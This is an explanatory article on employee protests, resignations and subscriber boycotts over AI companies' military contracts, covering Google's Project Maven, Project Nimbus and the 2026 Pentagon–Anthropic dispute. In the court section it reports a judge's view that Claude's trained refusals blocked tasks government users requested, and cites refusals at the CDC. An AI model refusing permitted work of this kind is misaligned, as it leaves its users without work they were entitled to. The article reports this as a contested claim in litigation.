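# Staff protests and resignations over military contracts at AI companies, and consumer boycotts of AI subscriptions

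## Background: what AI companies sell to armed forces, and how staff and customers object

Employees and customers use protests and boycotts to try to change which contracts AI companies sign with armed forces, or the terms of those contracts. Since 2018, employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and other companies have petitioned, refused assignments and resigned over such contracts. Customers began to protest in 2026, when OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with models for classified work and a campaign urged subscribers to cancel ChatGPT, the company's chatbot. Most of the recent disputes are over contracts with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

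### What armed forces buy

Armed forces rent cloud computing (storage and processing power in remote data centres) from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They also buy image-analysis software that finds vehicles, buildings or people in drone and satellite footage. In 2018, Google's work on such software for the Pentagon's Project Maven set off the first large staff protest. The data company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which grew out of that project and now includes commercial language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals.

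Language models are the newest of these purchases and the most disputed. On unclassified systems, staff use them mainly through the GenAI.mil platform, which had more than 1.3 million users in its first five months, according to the Department of War's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (1 May 2026). User counts are weak evidence of usefulness. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported for the trade site DefenseScoop that one official needs four hours on government systems for work that takes 20 minutes at home on a private subscription.

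Work on classified networks is more sensitive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first developer of frontier models (the most capable of their time) to supply these networks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. The military has accessed a special version, Claude Gov, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic cannot see what military users type into it. AI companies' staff and customers know even less about military use, so they mostly protest against contracts and published terms.

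### Usage policies, red lines and lawful use

A usage policy lists the conditions a customer accepts with a product. Red lines are uses a company says it will not allow, chiefly mass domestic surveillance and weapons that act without human control. An all-lawful-uses clause is a contract term that lets a government customer use a model for any purpose the law permits. A company can announce red lines and still sign such a clause. Its red lines then hold only where the law also prohibits those uses, unless the contract includes exceptions or the company keeps its own technical controls.

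Purchased data is the clearest case where an all-lawful-uses clause would permit what a red line against mass domestic surveillance would forbid. US agencies may buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI can assemble these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. Much of that would be lawful today. Weapons raise the same problem. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), in a letter of 6 July to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, noted that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The department's Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive is a policy that the department can rewrite.

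Limits also differ in how they are enforced. Anthropic trains its models to decline some requests, runs software on its commercial service that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and writes a usage policy. On Claude Gov, the monitoring software cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The company therefore depended largely on the Pentagon keeping its word about the two red lines, a point on which two courts later differed.

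### Where the money comes from

AI companies have four main sources of revenue. Individuals buy consumer subscriptions, which are usually monthly and can be cancelled in a few minutes. Businesses buy accounts for their employees, often under longer contracts. Developers who connect a model to their own software through an interface called an API pay according to how much text the model reads and writes. Most heavy API users are companies, so "enterprise revenue" usually means business accounts and API use combined. Governments sign separate contracts, often through a cloud provider or defence contractor.

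A subscription boycott directly affects only an AI company's consumer revenue. Government contracts can be small and still affect its other revenue, because Pentagon contractors are also ordinary business customers. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon's AI office was worth up to $200 million over two years.

### Ways to object, and what they cost

Signing a petition is the easiest way for an employee to object. It takes minutes, and the main risk is that managers read the names, which is why some letters accept anonymous signatures. Employees can also address a court. Staff of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in support of Anthropic in March 2026 "in their personal capacities", according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Refusing work is riskier. An engineer who declines a military project may get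 a transfer, a bad review or a dismissal, and most American employees have no contract that protects them against dismissal. Union action spreads the risk over many people but takes months of organising, and strikers lose pay. US labour law protects workers who act together over wages and conditions, but its protection is much less certain when their complaint is about a customer.

In a protest resignation, an employee leaves over an objection to the employer's conduct and states the reason publicly or to colleagues. The employee gives up salary, often unvested company shares, and any further say inside the company. A well-known researcher can find another job quickly, and so loses less than a junior colleague or someone whose visa depends on the job.

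Customers can boycott a company, which means organising a refusal to buy from it in order to change its conduct or punish it. They can also "buycott" a company, deliberately buying from it to reward its conduct. Someone who moves from one chatbot to a rival may be doing both. An individual who switches loses their chat history and has to learn some new habits, while a business that has built software on a model must test and rewrite that software before it can leave. This can take months. In early March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By 10 September it had moved about 90% of the classified work, according to an estimate that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, gave to Vincent and other reporters.

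### The arguments for and against defence work

Executives who favour defence work argue that democracies need it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies against autocratic adversaries, and the company's policy for military users allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) similarly argues that likely opponents are building AI into their forces and that American forces need strong models too. OpenAI also argued that such an important technology should develop in close collaboration with the democratic process.

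Defence officials take that last argument further, concluding that a supplier should not set its own limits on lawful operations. Hegseth told Anthropic that vendors would never hold a veto over the department. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, Joel Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that uncertainty follows when the maker of a critical tool reserves control over its lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says a commander has to know that the tool will work.

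Some opponents object to any involvement in warfare. In 2018, Google employees petitioned their chief executive against Project Maven, saying the company should not be in the business of war. Warren objects to the terms, writing that a standard of "all lawful use" leaves room for gross violations of civil liberties and for harm to civilians. She also wrote that the department had given Congress no meaningful account of its testing or safeguards. Amodei objects more narrowly to autonomous weapons because he thinks present models are too unreliable to run them, though he thinks such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. He said the department had turned down an offer of joint research on the problem.

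Much of the disagreement is about whether existing law is adequate. If it is, a company that adds its own limits is replacing elected officials' judgment with its own. If the law lags behind the technology, as Amodei says of surveillance, a promise to obey it gives people little protection, and a supplier's contract is one of the few places to set stronger limits. The 2018 petitioners would have objected whatever the law or the contract said.

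### The dispute of February 2026

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over the GenAI.mil platform. In autumn 2025 the department said Claude could go onto the platform only if Anthropic removed every usage restriction and accepted all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every department contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

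Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording by email from December to early March, but their accounts of what Anthropic wanted differ. Amodei described guardrails based on knowledge of how the models fail, and offered to help the department move to another supplier if it preferred one. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting on 4 December, that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. He took this to mean that Anthropic claimed the right to approve operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operations beyond the usage policies.

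On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. A supply-chain risk designation is a department finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in defence work. *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reported that the $200 million agreement was also at stake. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable.

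At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have cut off many business customers regardless of how they used Claude. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that the law gave him no such power, that contractors would lose Claude only for Pentagon work, and that it would sue.

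The formal letter arrived on 4 March and was closer to Anthropic's reading than to Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of department contracts. Michael had emailed Amodei that morning about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it within hours of Anthropic's statement. The company published three red lines, which rule out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". It also published part of the contract, which opens by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes".

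The exceptions that follow rely on existing rules. The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Intelligence work on private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and with named surveillance statutes. The system also may not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". Read alone, these sentences add little to what the rules already forbid. For example, the first would not cover a weapon for which no rule requires human control.

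OpenAI responds that the contract is only one of several safeguards. It supplies the models from its own cloud rather than on devices in the field, where an autonomous weapon would need them. It also runs its own filters, keeps staff with security clearances involved, and can terminate the contract if the government breaks it. When asked about the risk that officials might loosen the rules, the company said the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. The published extract gives a version date only for Directive 3000.09.

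Whether Anthropic could have had the same deal is disputed. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said that Anthropic had rejected the compromise OpenAI accepted, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had not agreed, asked the Defense Department to offer all AI companies the same terms, and opposed the designation. The two companies disagreed on the substance of surveillance limits. OpenAI relied on the department's view that mass domestic surveillance is illegal, while Amodei objected that some of it is legal. Terms added on 2 March partly addressed his objection by barring deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased personal data. By then staff letters were circulating and the campaign to cancel ChatGPT had begun.

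### The agreements of May 2026 and the courts

On 1 May the department announced agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the first announcement named seven companies and that Oracle joined the same day. The companies include model developers and suppliers of chips and cloud computing. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, had not released a model when Warren wrote in July.

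The Pentagon did not publish the contracts. Warren asked for the full text, and whether any of the eight companies had obtained narrower terms that the Pentagon had refused to Anthropic. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell how far each contract includes the company's red lines. OpenAI restated its three red lines in principles of 8 July and said that its contracts contain them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

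The agreements also made any one supplier easier to replace. Michael told reporters in September that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and that soldiers using Maven preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude. He is a party to the dispute, so his comparison deserves some caution. But the military clearly has a wider choice of suppliers, which makes any later refusal by a company or its staff less of a threat.

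Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had designated it under two statutes. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under section 3252. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but noted that the department was free to choose another vendor. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026).

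The courts disagreed about facts as well as statutes. Lin treated the military usage policy as only a contractual limit, because Anthropic cannot monitor or change a model once it is deployed. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, stressed that the company trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. He thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In California, the government's lawyers had repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov.

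Katsas also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. If she is right about the decision's reach, it makes it riskier for any company to give protesting staff the limits they ask for.

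On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing. The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three earlier rulings for the executive. Until the court acts, contractors must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work despite the injunction in California, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

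### Three questions

It is difficult to establish what staff protests have changed. OpenAI made its additions of 2 March days after the first protests, but it was also facing cancellations and public criticism, and it says the department shared its aim. Crediting the staff requires an estimate of what would have happened without their protests. Making that estimate takes case histories that establish who decided what, when, and under which other pressures, as well as comparisons with protests that failed. Surveys can also show how widely colleagues shared the objection.

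Personnel records can show who resigned from an AI company's safety team, the staff whose main work is preventing harm from the company's models, and whether the team survived. They are poor evidence of replaceability, meaning how much of a leaver's work a successor would do equally well. Better evidence on replaceability comes from theory and from fields where researchers have measured output before and after the loss of a key person.

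Within days of the start of a consumer boycott, app and card-payment data can show a jump in churn, the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period. These data miss most of what businesses and governments pay. That revenue appears later in company accounts, where any effect of a boycott is mixed with the growth of the whole market. Sales studies of older boycotts offer a guide to how long such effects usually last.

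## Case histories, 2018 to 2020: Google's Project Maven and protests at Microsoft and Amazon

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018 is the best-known case of a technology company giving up military work after its staff protested. Despite the programme's secrecy, the case is relatively well documented, because employees leaked emails and accounts of meetings at the time and the journalist Katrina Manson later conducted hundreds of interviews for a 2026 book about the project. Protests at Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Clarifai in the same period were less successful.

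### What the software did and what Google supplied

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could detect and identify objects in the footage in up to 38 categories, according to *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, the article by Conger and Cameron that revealed Google's role.

The software examined the video one frame at a time and marked whatever it recognised. An analyst then judged whether each mark was right and whether it mattered. The marks flickered because the software could recognise an object in one frame and miss it in the next. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson told Hendrix that analysts in Somalia, where the military first tried the software, found it so distracting that they soon stopped using it. They went back to it with help from a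 specialist, and during one live raid it detected a person hiding in the bushes whom no analyst had seen. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

A Google spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the company supplied open-source software for recognising objects in unclassified data, "for non-offensive uses only". But Google did more than supply software. Its staff visited drone analysts at Beale Air Force Base in October 2017, and its engineers kept refining the product with the military, including its user interface, according to an internal timeline obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018). Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, hoped for what Manson called "a kind of Google Earth for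 war", a map that would display what the algorithms had found.

Google won the work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, under terms that ruled out press releases unless both sides agreed. In an email at the time, Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months. She also expected spending of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this to be Google's future revenue, but Black may have meant the Pentagon's budget for all of Maven's suppliers. Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million.

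Executives wanted Maven for more than the initial fee. They connected it with JEDI, a planned Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which Black called "priceless".

### The protest, February to June 2018

Word of the project spread on an internal mailing list in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Employees then wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking Google to pull out of Maven and announce that it would not "ever build warfare technology". The New York Times reported more than 3,100 signatures in April, Gizmodo (2018) nearly 4,000 in May, and a news report reposted on secnia.go.th more than 4,600 in late June. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees that spring, so roughly one in twenty signed.

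Greene defended the project at a staff meeting, and she and others then hosted debates with speakers from both sides. Managers had promised news of an ethics policy within a few weeks, but by May staff had seen nothing. About a dozen employees resigned that month. Some objected to AI in drone warfare, and others said that executives had stopped listening to staff or had become less open about controversial business. One told Gizmodo, "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave." Kelleher (2018) wrote in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that dozens had left. The lower figure is more reliable, because Gizmodo interviewed several of those who resigned and the later news report counted 13.

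Engadget (2018) reported that a handful of Google engineers went further than signing and refused to build a security tool that could have opened up more military contracts. Their refusal mattered commercially because Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, did not yet have a cloud product for secret government data, and it could hardly win large defence contracts without one.

In May, more than 90 academics published an open letter calling on Google to end its work on Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. By the start of June, more than 700 academics had signed a letter urging Google to drop the contract, The Intercept (2018) reported.

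In mid-May the pressure still seemed to have had little effect on management. On 1 June Greene told cloud staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. She said the backlash had been bad for the company, according to three people at the meeting cited in Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018).

This is strong evidence that the protest changed Google's decision. Before the staff found out, executives were planning for growth, and afterwards the executive in charge named the backlash as a reason to stop. The employees' share of the credit is harder to judge, since the backlash also came from journalists and academics. In September 2017, months before the protest, Google Cloud's chief scientist, Fei-Fei Li, had warned colleagues that military AI would be "red meat to the media". The employees turned a risk that executives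 already feared into a real problem. They got less than they asked for, because Google completed the contract instead of cancelling it.

### The AI Principles

In its AI Principles, published on 7 June 2018, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for any other technology "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would continue to work with governments and the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

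The employees had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", a much broader category. Google's narrower promise may not even have excluded Maven. Google had always said that the software only flagged images for people to review, so it could have argued that the software's principal purpose was to save analysts' time. The surveillance promise was open to interpretation too, because Google did not say which norms it meant. Google also judged for itself whether a project complied.

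The principles had some effect. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, saying that it could not be sure the work would fit the principles and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The missing certifications might have been enough on their own. Google removed the weapons commitment in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

### What happened to the work

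Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. The Maven team then kept using them while another company maintained them. That arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped its Maven work, according to Kraus.

Google could still sell computing power to Project Maven after it stopped supplying image recognition. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed company would take over the work and use Google's standard cloud computing for some of it. Walker added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

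Cukor turned to Palantir, whose software he had used in Afghanistan, for the display he had wanted from Google. Over about six months, Palantir competed with other companies and developed a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System. Its business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the system for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used it to find potential Russian targets, and on its busiest day passed 267 of them to Ukrainian forces. In May 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five US commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The contract was worth up to $480 million, and a year later the Pentagon raised the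 ceiling to $1.3 billion.

In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, a status that brings stable long-term funding (Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said Maven had since replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

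Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had increased demand. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives these figures and quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Stanley was promoting the system, and a count of strikes does not show how many depended on Maven or hit the right target. Still, despite the 2018 protest, Maven has grown from a pilot project for sorting drone video into one of the US military's main tools for choosing targets, the use of AI that the protest's supporters most feared.

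### The argument over national security

Robert Work, who had approved Maven as deputy defence secretary, was the most prominent critic of Google's withdrawal. In June 2018 he said that the employees had created "an enormous moral hazard for themselves". He accepted that analysing drone video might lead to a strike, but argued that it might also "save 500 Americans or 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*, he said the Pentagon had deliberately begun with "the absolute least objectionable thing".

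Work and others also accused Google of a double standard over China. Work argued in Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) that the company's ventures there indirectly helped the Chinese armed forces. The Star (2018) reported that General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it "inexplicable" that American technology companies would seek business in China while avoiding the Pentagon. Dunford repeated the charge at a Senate hearing in March 2019. Acting Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan said there that he had not heard Google "refuse" to work with the department, only that it lacked willingness, according to the transcript in the Office of Senator Hawley's *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing "Direct Benefit" to China's Military* (2019).

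Google denied working with the Chinese military and pointed to its ongoing Pentagon work. Elsa Kania, who studied Chinese military technology at the Center for a New American Security, found no definitive public evidence that Google's activities had directly helped China's armed forces, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. The charge is about Google's consistency and does not show that leaving Maven weakened American forces.

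During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten Afghan civilians. Maven played no part in the strike. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

Some delay is plausible, because Cukor had regarded Google as the best supplier in the world and had to find others. But the rest of the claim is speculative. Even if Maven had been developed faster, it would have had to be running on that drone's video and recognise the people as civilians, and the commanders would have had to accept the result. Maven's early record gives little reason to think this would have happened. Google's algorithms had also stayed in use after the company left.

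One Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how." Kraus replied that software can save lives by quickly spotting civilians and warning signs that people miss, but agreed that its overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. More efficient targeting can also lead commanders to order more strikes. Some of the employees who opposed Maven also believed that people, not algorithms, should be responsible for work that could end in a killing, an objection that better accuracy would not remove.

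The public cannot check most of these claims. The Intercept (2019) reported that when a journalist requested records on Maven, the Pentagon withheld all of them, arguing in a December 2018 memo that disclosure would risk serious harm. Manson's interviews are the best substitute, though many of the people she spoke to had built the system and had reputations to protect. On the available evidence, Google's departure probably slowed the project somewhat between 2018 and 2020. It had a more lasting effect by giving a struggling supplier the chance to build the system the military now uses.

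### Protests at Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai

In June 2018 Axios' *What we're reading* reported a concern that an example as prominent as Google's withdrawal would deter other companies from military work. It mostly did not, even at companies where staff protested.

In November 2018 Microsoft won a contract worth about $480 million to adapt its HoloLens headset for the US Army. The headset displays information over the wearer's view, and the Army wanted it to help soldiers detect and engage an enemy first. In February 2019 employees published an open letter that soon had more than 100 signatures. They wrote, "we refuse to create technology for warfare and oppression" (quoted by AMU Edge), and asked Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and appoint an independent ethics board.

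Within days the chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedom. The company had already said that employees with ethical objections could ask to move to other work. It kept the contract, and in 2021 the Army agreed to buy headsets worth up to $21.9 billion over ten years. Soldiers then reported headaches and nausea, and Congress cut the programme's funding. In 2025 the defence company Anduril took it over. Microsoft lost the business because of problems with the product, not because of the staff protest.

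In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union published documents showing that Amazon was marketing Rekognition, its face recognition software, to police departments. Employees wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking him to stop selling it to the police and to stop providing cloud hosting to Palantir, which supplied the US immigration authorities. More than 450 had signed the letter by October. Andy Jassy, who ran the cloud business, defended sales to police at a staff meeting and said that Amazon could cut off customers who misused the product. In May 2019 a shareholder proposal to ban sales of Rekognition to governments won about 2% of the vote.

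On 10 June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and it later extended the suspension indefinitely. This had been the employees' main demand, but it came two years after their letter and during nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM had given up general-purpose face recognition two days earlier, and researchers had published evidence that Amazon's software made more errors on women with darker skin. The employees may have helped make the subject embarrassing for Amazon, but the timing suggests that the events of June 2020 mattered much more. Amazon did not meet the employees' demand about Palantir.

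Clarifai, a small New York company that makes image-recognition software, also worked on Maven. Its chief executive, Matthew Zeiler, publicly defended the work in June 2018, the same month Google decided to leave. In January 2019, employees asked him in an internal letter whether the company's technology would end up in autonomous weapons. He told a staff meeting that it would probably contribute to them one day, and he rejected the idea of an internal ethics officer as unsuitable for such a small company. Liz O'Sullivan, an employee who had pressed the issue, resigned and publicly explained her reasons. Clarifai continued its military work.

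Exemptions for individual employees did become common. Manson told Hendrix that many companies put government work in particular departments and let employees who objected work elsewhere. This satisfied some of them and removed a reason to resign, while the company kept the contract. It also weakened the threat of refusal, since managers could staff a military project with people who had chosen it. By May 2026, Google had signed a new agreement with the Pentagon, and Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that its employees had only limited leverage.

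## Case histories, 2021 to 2025: Israeli military contracts and the end of Google's weapons pledge

Google left Project Maven by letting a short contract run out, but the next contract its staff fought, Project Nimbus, was much harder to leave. Under Nimbus, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government for at least seven years, on terms that forbid them to stop because of a boycott. Google dismissed about 50 employees over protests against Nimbus, with no known change to the contract. Microsoft sold to the Israeli military on ordinary commercial terms and withdrew some services in 2025.

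### Project Nimbus and its terms

Israel's finance ministry chose Google and Amazon for a shared contract in spring 2021. The contract is worth $1.2 billion and gives government bodies, including the military, access to cloud computing and AI tools, according to The Intercept (2024). Google expected to earn far more than its share. An internal report estimated that a data centre built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027, because Google could also sell to the financial sector and to companies such as the drug maker Teva, The Intercept (2025) reported.

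The full contract is not public. Leaked finance ministry documents contain two unusual terms, according to an article by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, reposted as Transcend's *‘No Restrictions’ and a Secret ‘Wink’*. The first bars Google and Amazon from restricting how Israel uses their products, even if a use breaches their terms of service. The second requires either company to secretly tell Israel if a foreign court orders it to hand over Israeli data. The company does this by making a payment that matches that country's telephone code, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1). Both companies denied that they would evade a legal order, and Google said that its usual policies govern Nimbus, according to Guardian reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Intercept had already seen contract documents and a company email showing that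 Nimbus runs under "adjusted" terms drafted by Google and the Israeli government together, though it is not known how these differ from the usual ones.

Google has also played down the military's role. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described Nimbus as a finance ministry tender, according to KQED, but Israel's description lists the defence ministry and the armed forces among the bodies running the project. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that both are Nimbus customers and that two state-owned arms makers, Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, must buy their cloud services through the project.

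Google's standard reply is that the work is "not directed at" classified or highly sensitive military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. This does not rule out other military work, and it describes what Google intends rather than what the customer does. According to the internal report, Google would be unable to oversee how Israel used its tools. The military buys the service, but outsiders do not know what it runs there, and the protesters have not shown that a particular strike or surveillance operation relied on Nimbus.

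### From letters to sit-ins

The protest began in October 2021, when The Guardian published an anonymous letter that more than 90 Google employees and more than 300 Amazon employees had signed internally. In August 2022 Ariel Koren, a marketing manager who had campaigned against Nimbus, resigned from Google and accused it of retaliating by ordering her to move to Brazil. Google and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces most private-sector labour law, both investigated her complaint and found no wrongdoing.

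The war in Gaza that followed Hamas's attack in October 2023 made the campaign more urgent. In March 2024 Google fired an engineer who had interrupted a speech by the head of its Israeli business. TIME's *Google Workers Revolt Over $1.2 Billion Contract With Israel* then described the growing dissent, and days later the magazine published details of a draft contract under which Google would charge the Israeli defence ministry for consulting.

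On 16 April 2024, employees organised by the campaign No Tech for Apartheid occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, for nearly ten hours, while others protested in Seattle. In Sunnyvale they sat in the office of Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees soon afterwards, saying they had obstructed colleagues' work and blocked access to its premises (Alba and Love, 2024). It dismissed about 20 more the next week. The campaign put the total at around 50, a figure Google declined to confirm to National Review.

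The campaign said that Google had dismissed bystanders, while Google said it had confirmed that everyone it dismissed took part in disruption inside its buildings. Pichai wrote to staff that week that Google was a business and not a place to debate politics, whereas managers had held debates about Maven.

Former employees filed a complaint with the NLRB on 29 April 2024, alleging that the dismissals were illegal retaliation, according to HR Dive. They argued that the protest had been peaceful and directly connected to their working conditions. The NLRB's *Google, LLC* (2024) lists a charge with the same date and kind of allegation, which was still open in May 2026.

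### The DeepMind letter and the end of the weapons pledge

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research division, is based in London. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that the military would never use the lab's technology. Google later integrated the lab more closely into the company. Google's cloud business sells DeepMind's models to customers including governments.

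In a letter dated 16 May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees asked their leaders to end the division's involvement with military organisations. TIME, which revealed the letter that August, reported that the signatories made up about 5% of the division. They did not take a position on any particular war. They cited press reports about Nimbus and argued that work with armed forces and arms makers conflicted with Google's AI Principles, the 2018 document that ruled out AI for weapons. They wanted managers to investigate whether militaries were using DeepMind's technology through Google's cloud, cut off any that were, and set up a body to prevent future military use.

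Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, told staff in June that the division would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance. Four employees told TIME in August that they had received no meaningful response. About the same share of the workforce signed the letter as had signed the Maven petition. But fewer than 200 people signed it, rather than thousands, it stayed private for three months, and nobody is known to have resigned over it at the time.

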